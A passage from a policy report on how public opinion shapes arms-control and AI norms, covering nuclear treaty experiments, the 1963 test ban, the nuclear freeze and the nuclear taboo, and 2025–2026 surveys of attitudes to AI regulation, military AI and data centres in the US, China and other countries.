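Since 2017 the US government has tried to discredit the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which most Americans support when a survey describes it. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, tested the government's arguments on a national sample of 1,219 people. Some read one of three arguments: that the country needs nuclear weapons for protection against other nuclear powers, that the ban would undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or that the ban has weak enforcement and verification. Others received a group cue, a signal about what other people think, and a control group read no message.

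Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis and reproduced the main results. Among respondents who saw no message, 72% of women and 58% of men wanted the United States to join the treaty.

| Message | Change in support, everyone | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security argument | −17.0 points | −27.6 | −7.5 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty argument | −8.4 points | −20.0 | +2.9 |
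| Enforcement argument | −19.1 points | −21.9 | −17.1 |
| Group cue | −10.4 points | −17.6 | −4.2 |

Each of these estimates has a margin of error of about nine points. The small rise among men could easily be due to chance, though Daarstad and colleagues treat it as a real increase. The security and enforcement arguments clearly reduced support, with the security argument having its largest effect among Republicans and the enforcement argument among Democrats.

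The messages made participants less willing to join this treaty but hardly changed what they thought of nuclear weapons themselves. A government that opposed a treaty on AI could therefore agree with people about the danger and say that the treaty could not be enforced, without having to persuade them that AI was safe.

This is good evidence that leaders can lower support for a norm. It is weaker evidence that they create public opinion, since most participants in the control group supported the treaty although their government opposed it. Participants also heard only one side, whereas campaigners would normally respond. In a seminar announced in the Belfer Center's *Superpower Norm Suppression*, Gibbons described how the United States has often tried to prevent new norms since the Cold War, usually by keeping them out of multilateral treaties. If the government turned its own public against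 a treaty, it would face less pressure at home to change this policy.

### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

The evidence that public opinion came first is stronger for the nuclear test ban than for most arms agreements. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive ash over the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Tens of millions of Japanese signed petitions against nuclear weapons. Within weeks of the accident, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

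Scientists then helped make fallout a common worry in the United States. The chemist Linus Pauling collected thousands of scientists' signatures against testing. Researchers in St Louis asked parents for their children's baby teeth so they could measure strontium-90, a radioactive element that reached children through milk. On 1 November 1961, tens of thousands of women marched or stopped work in about sixty American cities.

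Officials noticed the protests against nuclear testing. In 1958 President Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that continued testing was reducing support for the United States abroad. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States followed. The pause shows that public opinion could put testing on the agenda, but not that it could sustain a moratorium.

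The American public had pushed the government towards a nuclear test ban for years before President Kennedy agreed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in July 1963. Even so, he was not sure the Senate would approve it, and much of the mail reaching Congress opposed it. He then led the public to accept the treaty, helping to set up a citizens' committee that advertised and lobbied for ratification. Harris polls found that about half of Americans fully supported the treaty in July and about 80% did in September, when the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

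The American movement against nuclear testing faded soon after the treaty, although the superpowers went on testing underground. People had mainly wanted to stop the contamination of their children's milk. A public alarmed by AI agents breaking into websites might likewise lose interest once the break-ins stopped, even if developers were still building more dangerous systems.

Khrushchev also agreed to the test ban, although he had no election to fear. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that in 1962 he had suggested a test ban that exempted underground tests to the minister in charge of the Soviet bomb programme. Sakharov may have overestimated his influence, because the idea was already familiar from earlier negotiations.

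### The nuclear freeze and Reagan's return to talks

In 1980 the American researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea of a freeze spread through churches, town meetings and city councils. Up to a million people demonstrated for disarmament in New York in June 1982, and voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it that year. Polls generally found that about 70% or more of Americans supported it.

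Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 wanting to build up American forces before negotiating. But his government opened talks on intermediate-range missiles that November, when protests in Western Europe were alarming American allies, and on long-range weapons the following June.

The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that the protests helped bring Reagan into negotiations. He says protest can do this by threatening a president with lost votes, encouraging members of Congress to demand talks, and strengthening officials inside the government who already want them. Congress had leverage because Reagan needed it to fund the new MX missile, and some members made their votes depend on a more flexible negotiating position.

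There is fairly good evidence for Knopf's claim that the movement influenced the decision to negotiate, but the movement did much less to shape the terms. Reagan rejected the freeze throughout. The House of Representatives passed a weakened freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate never did, and new American missiles arrived in Europe late that year. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. Millions of people must have favoured the freeze but voted for Reagan because other issues mattered more to them.

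The treaty on intermediate-range missiles came only in 1987, after Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy. Reagan also had a horror of nuclear war that his aides did not always share. A president without it might have opened the same talks to calm the public and then let them fail.

### Does the public uphold the nuclear taboo?

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that governments have not used nuclear weapons since 1945 partly because of a taboo, a shared belief that using them is wrong even when it would be militarily useful. According to Smetana and colleagues' summary of her findings, American leaders felt acute public opposition to using the weapons, and this was one of the main reasons they did not use them in conflicts with North Korea, China and North Vietnam. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained to colleagues about the taboo and wanted to remove it. His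 complaint is better evidence that the taboo constrained leaders than a speech praising restraint would be, because he had no reason to invent the constraint.

In a 2013 study, however, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked ordinary Americans whether they would prefer a nuclear or a conventional strike on a terrorist nuclear laboratory in Syria. When both were equally likely to work, only about a fifth of participants preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike had a 90% chance of success and the conventional one 45%, about half did. A taboo should have kept more people from basing their choice on which weapon was more likely to work.

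In a later study by Sagan and Valentino, more than half of Americans preferred a nuclear attack on a densely populated Iranian city to a ground invasion expected to kill many American soldiers. Other researchers have found less support. Smetana and colleagues summarize findings that reminders of the laws and ethics of war and vivid descriptions of a nuclear explosion each lowered approval for bombing a city. Surveys by Lauren Sukin and by David Allison and colleagues also found little support for nuclear strikes on North Korea.

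Tannenwald and her critics are partly describing different people at different times. Surveys taken since 2010 cannot show what presidents feared in the 1950s, and people may answer differently in a real crisis, when they see pictures of the dead on television. But the surveys make it hard to believe that public revulsion alone maintains the norm. In war games and surveys, officials have often been more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons, and allies and military planners have their own reasons to object to their use.

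The experiment on advisers raises the more worrying possibility that public opinion can weaken the norm as well as protect it, since officials may become more willing to use nuclear weapons when the public supports their use.

### Norms that few people asked for

Governments have also created norms with very little public demand. In 1972, after years of close shadowing and several collisions, the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. They agreed not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships. Naval officers handled most of the work and met every year to review incidents. The meetings continued through the tense early 1980s, possibly because so few people were watching that neither government had to look tough.

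Voters also had little influence on Nixon's 1969 decision to give up biological weapons, or on the ban on blinding lasers, which most people had never heard of. These cases refute the claim that public opinion must always change first. But governments gave up little in both cases, so neither shows that officials would accept a demanding limit without public pressure.

An AI incident channel resembles the naval agreement because specialists could run it and no company would lose a product. A limit on training would face organised, well-funded opponents, and governments would probably need voters' support to resist them.

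### Starting, ratifying and keeping a norm

A norm needs the least public support when it is starting. A government can sign a declaration or propose a resolution without asking its legislature, so a minister and a few experts may be enough. Public concern helps by giving ministers a reason to spend time on the subject.

Ratifying a treaty is harder, particularly in the United States, where 34 of the 100 senators can block one. In 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty banning all nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, although polls put public support at around 80%. Support had been about as high when the Senate approved the 1963 treaty. But in 1999 almost all the Republicans, who held the majority, voted against the treaty, and few of them had reason to fear losing their seats over an issue that mattered little to most voters.

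Supporters of a treaty therefore have to make it matter more to voters and find allies in both parties. Winning over more voters may add little if most already agree.

When a norm comes under pressure, the public may itself want to abandon it. Frightened people can support weapons they used to condemn, and Russia's neighbours left the landmine treaty when their governments felt threatened. If Americans learned or feared that China had cheated on an AI agreement, voters who had wanted a limit might demand a race. Verification can reduce that danger by showing whether the fear is justified, and laws or professional habits can slow a government down until the panic passes.

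### Public opinion in China

Chinese citizens cannot vote out the national government, but the Communist Party still tracks their opinions through surveys, petitions and social media because it wants to avoid unrest. In November 2022 protests against Covid restrictions spread to several cities, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. The protests were probably not the only reason, because the restrictions were damaging the economy and no longer containing the virus.

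Experiments give a clearer idea of what local officials respond to. In a 2016 study, Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help with welfare payments to 2,103 county governments. About a third replied. The reply rate rose by roughly 8 to 10 percentage points when the request mentioned that people might protest together or complain to higher officials. Claiming to be a loyal party member made no clear difference.

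In a separate survey experiment on 1,377 provincial and city leaders, Tianguang Meng, Pan and Ping Yang found that officials were willing to consider citizens' suggestions unless they saw the citizens as hostile to the state. Both studies concern local government. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on the leaders who decide China's policy towards the United States.

China's leadership manages public opinion on foreign affairs as well as responding to it. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss has shown that it allows some nationalist protests and stops others. It let crowds gather at American diplomatic missions in 1999, after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but prevented such protests in 2001, when an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter. Protests can make it politically risky for Beijing to back down, so allowing them signals resolve. The same nationalism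 could make a concession on AI harder if the public saw it as giving in to Washington.

On technical matters, Chinese officials also respond to experts and to China's reputation abroad. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped create babies with edited genes. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the work within days, and it caused an international outcry. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and an amendment to the criminal law made implanting gene-edited embryos an offence from 2021. Chinese rules had already prohibited such work, so the outcry led the government to strengthen and enforce a norm it had accepted on paper.

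China also stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1996 and signed the comprehensive test ban without any public campaign at home. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston attributes this largely to China's concern for its image and to a small group of Chinese arms control specialists who had contact with foreign colleagues. China would give up more by accepting a limit on AI than it did by signing the test ban, because it had just completed a series of tests and could keep its existing weapons. But anyone hoping to persuade Chinese leaders would probably do better to work with scientists those leaders already consult than to wait for a mass movement.

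## What people in different countries want from AI rules

People in most surveyed countries favour regulating AI and want the rules to put safety first. They agree less on whether countries should write those rules together. In a seven-country experiment, respondents in five countries preferred international rules, Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. International rules therefore appeal least in the two countries whose agreement matters most for frontier AI. Nearly all the surveys were done before the break-in at Hugging Face became public in July 2026, so opinion may have shifted since.

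### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States. The survey company Dynata recruited at least 2,000 people online in each country in December 2025. Participants read a short account of AI's benefits and risks in the workplace, policing and warfare, then chose between two imaginary proposals three times for each field. Each proposal aimed at either people's safety or technological innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

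Before the experiment, participants rated how strongly they agreed that AI needs regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. National averages ranged from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China.

Each main result is a marginal mean, which is the share of proposals with a given feature that people chose, whatever else the proposals contained. People picked one proposal from each pair, so a feature that makes no difference scores 50%. Proposals for safety scored about 56% and proposals for innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 points. Government rules scored only about 3 points higher than company rules, and international rules scored higher than national ones by about the same amount.

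These gaps understate how often people chose safety when they had to give something up for it. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. In the other pairs, people picked the safety proposal about 61% of the time. The same calculation gives about 53% for international rules. These percentages don't measure how many people hold each preference, because a large group with a mild preference and a small group with a strong one can produce the same figure.

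The table gives the gaps in percentage points. A negative number means people preferred the second option, and an asterisk marks a gap that could easily be due to chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
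| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Chinese respondents cared most about having the government in charge instead of companies. The estimates imply that they would choose a safety rule written by governments 58% of the time if it were national and 54% if it were international, compared with 47% for a national safety rule written by companies. If Beijing signed an international agreement, its public would like it slightly less than a national law but would not reject it.

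Warfare is a partial exception. Across the seven countries, the preference for international rules was strongest for military AI, at 5 points. But Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules in this area, and Americans again had no clear preference.

### What the experiment leaves out

Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask about training limits, superintelligence or treaties. "International" rules could mean a binding agreement or a shared guideline, and participants did not know which countries would take part. An American who would agree to rules with Britain may not want to agree to the same rules with China. The proposals also did not describe any concrete drawbacks. Someone who chooses safety over innovation in a survey might object if the rule delayed a new medicine or closed a local employer.

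The samples also had problems. About 39% of participants, and more than half in India, failed a test of whether they were reading the questions. Excluding them made the preferences slightly stronger. Few people with little schooling took part in Britain, India and South Africa, so the statistical weights count some of them 16 or 17 times. Without the weights, the small preference for safety in China and India becomes statistically significant, which suggests it is real.

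Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the major powers' policies do not match what their citizens want. This is convincing for the United States, because current American policy resembles the least popular combination, in which companies regulate themselves at the national level to promote innovation. It is less convincing for China, where people like having the national government in charge and only slightly prefer safety to innovation.

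### Military AI in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of opinion on military AI. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos interviewed 1,000 people each in Britain, China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan and the United States. They rated six uses of AI from "not at all appropriate" (1) to "completely appropriate" (7). Three uses did not involve killing: analysing satellite images, recommending evacuation routes and controlling drones that jam enemy communications. The other three were finding targets for future air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat and running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

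The autonomous defence system had the least support in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, so opinions differed far more among people in the same country than between national averages.

Support for military use of AI was highest among people who thought AI benefits society, followed by those more willing to use military force. Contrary to what the researchers expected, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. They may have reasoned that if rivals will have a dangerous technology, their own armed forces need it too. The survey cannot show whether they did, but if so, warnings about dangerous AI could strengthen demands for a race as well as for restraint.

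People who objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less likely to accept the fully autonomous weapon, but no less likely to accept military AI overall. A norm that keeps people in control of lethal force would therefore have more public support than a general limit on military AI.

Americans also seem willing to ban lethal autonomous weapons by treaty. In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland gave 1,202 Americans a briefing and the arguments on both sides. Afterwards, 74% wanted the United States to work for a treaty against these weapons, with an international agency to enforce it, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Republicans and Democrats hardly differed, and overall support was down from 81% in 2024.

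Americans are fairly tolerant of an autonomous weapon in one survey and want to outlaw such weapons in another, but these views can be consistent. The weapon in the nine-country study was defensive, which makes it easier to accept, and a treaty would also bind other countries. People may accept the weapon while rivals can have it but still prefer that nobody had it, as a player in an assurance game would.

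### How wording changes American answers

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives the clearest evidence of how wording affects poll results. In June the institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%. But when the choice was between standards and the ban, 66% chose standards and only 21% chose the ban. Supporters and opponents of a ban could therefore both cite this poll truthfully, with one side reporting 63% support and the other 21%.

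Agree-or-disagree questions produced even larger majorities. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. People tend to agree with a reasonable statement when they have no alternative to choose from, and this statement does not specify who would enforce the rule.

In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of respondents wanted an immediate pause in advanced AI development, though their choice between standards and a ban suggests that many would accept less. The institute calls its research independent, but it paid for the poll, has argued for stricter AI rules, and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

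A poll not run by campaigners also found support for more AI regulation in general. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult US citizens in February and March 2026 for *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). It found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 8% thought it had done too much.

None of these surveys included a question about a treaty to limit frontier AI. The closest question, in the AI Policy Institute poll, was whether the United States should coordinate with its allies on AI standards. 55% supported this and 26% opposed it, a smaller majority than for any of the eight forms of federal oversight the institute tested. China is not a US ally, so the responses are little evidence of support for an agreement with China, which would matter most.

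Americans are also unsure whom to trust with AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults that the research organisation RAND ran in March and April 2025. When asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI, more people answered "none of the above" than chose any single kind of organisation. Over half of those who did choose one picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. People who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI leaned towards the US government or private firms.

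Sargent and colleagues take this as evidence that Americans are open to international oversight. But the question was about who should run the systems, not who should regulate them. Someone might want a company to run a model and an international body to inspect it.

### Would Americans accept restraint if China did not?

The most direct evidence comes from the polling company Change Research, which surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if these might give China the lead, but does not give the exact share. In a March 2025 survey by the same company, a majority also wanted to maintain the American lead and slow China's progress.

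This shows that many voters accept some risk of falling behind, but not that they would accept a halt to American training runs while Chinese ones continued. Stricter rules might set the United States back a few months, but a long halt could make it lose its lead altogether.

Voters may also misjudge how large that lead is. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults, found that in June 2026, 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in developing AI and 12% thought the United States was. Trump had put the American lead at a year or more. A president who argued that the country could safely pause because it was ahead would first have to convince many voters that it was ahead.

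In the same Pew survey, 43% of respondents called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, and another 34% called it "somewhat" important. Including the milder answer, the total is 77%, which is similar to the result of the RAND survey, where 72% rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10.

Older Americans' support for limits on AI may be the hardest to predict. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 73% of those aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. But older people also care most about American leadership, which 56% of them considered extremely or very important in a Pew Research Center survey, against 26% of adults under 30. The people most worried about AI could therefore turn against a limit if they thought China was ignoring it.

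| What Americans were choosing | Survey | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More regulation at home | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | University centre | 65% say the government has done too little |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Group that favours stricter rules | 78% to 8% for standards |
| A treaty against autonomous weapons | Program for Public Consultation, July–August 2025 | University programme | 74% in favour |
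| A temporary ban on more powerful AI | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Group that favours stricter rules | 63% against no regulation, 21% against standards |
| No superhuman AI until proven safe, or ever | Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | Campaigners for a ban | 64% in favour |
| Stricter rules even if China may take the lead | Swartz, April 2026 | Polling company | A majority in favour |

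### Data centres and the 2026 midterm elections

Politicians have more reason to act on public concern if it decides votes. AI affected the US congressional elections of November 2026, mainly through disputes over data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in its exit poll, though not the most important issue. Large majorities opposed having one in their community.

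Opposition to data centres helped Democratic candidates, and some, including Sherrod Brown in the Ohio Senate race, campaigned on it. Most Republican voters also opposed a data centre in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. Supporters of the nuclear freeze who voted for Reagan in 1984 made a similar choice.

Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that well-funded groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into election victories. If candidates conclude that this money is less of a threat than they feared, they may be more willing to support AI rules.

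Voters also approved most local measures to restrict data centres. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. This makes them weak evidence of a national movement against AI.

It is hard to know how much of this anger was about AI itself. Earlier polling by CBS News found that people worried about data centres' effects on the environment and local resources. But voters who thought AI does more harm than good were more likely to oppose a data centre nearby. Some opponents evidently cared about how the AI systems would be regulated, because the AI Policy Institute found that support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety and other rules,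 including protections for workers.

A politician can satisfy voters who object to a data center's location or electricity costs by moving the site or making the developer pay for its electricity, without restricting frontier AI. A company that loses one site can also train the same model elsewhere. So although the midterms made AI a more important election issue, they did not show that voters would reward a candidate for supporting an international limit.

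### How far surveys can measure Chinese opinion

The best comparable evidence on China comes from the two international studies, which included 2,036 Chinese respondents in the experiment on rules and 1,000 in the survey on military AI. Both suggest that the Chinese public is comfortable with AI. Chinese participants were the most optimistic about AI in the seven-country experiment, and support for military AI was higher in China and Taiwan than in the European samples. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans.

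Despite this optimism, Chinese respondents also agreed most strongly that AI needs regulation. They may expect their government to provide it. People in China might also hesitate to criticise official policy in a survey, which could inflate the stated preference for national government control.

The online samples from China also overrepresent educated people. Ipsos warns that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. In the seven-country experiment, 46% of the Chinese sample had a higher education. No Chinese respondent had a weight below 0.75, so those with a higher education still made up at least a third of the weighted sample, well above their share of China's adults. Chinese respondents also rated every proposal highly, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to a habit of answering scales more positively. Their choices between proposals are therefore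 more informative than their ratings. Neither study asked about a limit agreed with the United States or what China should do if the Americans paused first.

### Which divisions could stop a norm

Americans divide by party less over AI than over most issues, but the division could grow. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans wanted more regulation, while 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight issues tested, but it suggests that many people would follow their party's leaders if the leaders disagreed about AI regulation.

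Republicans also care more than Democrats about beating China. Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. This gap could matter for a treaty, because a minority of senators can block one and Republican senators answer mostly to Republican voters. It is less of a threat to domestic testing or incident reporting, which majorities in both parties favour.

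Preferences also differ by class. Lundgren and Tallberg compared respondents who had a high income, a higher education and a professional or managerial job with those who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over company rules was 8.6 points stronger. The two groups did not clearly differ on international rules. If officials listen mainly to business leaders and experts, as some research on American foreign policy suggests, they may underestimate public demand for safety.

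The division between countries is probably less serious than it looks, because neither the American nor the Chinese public seems likely to stop its government from signing an agreement the government wants. American respondents were indifferent between national and international rules, so a president is free to choose either. Chinese respondents only slightly preferred national rules, and their leaders do not face a national election.

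Most people want powerful AI to stay under human control, but they disagree about whether that requires a ban or only safety standards, and about which institution they would trust. A government that wants to avoid a limit on training can take advantage of this disagreement by offering mandatory tests instead. About two thirds of American voters would prefer such tests to a ban, according to the AI Policy Institute's figures.
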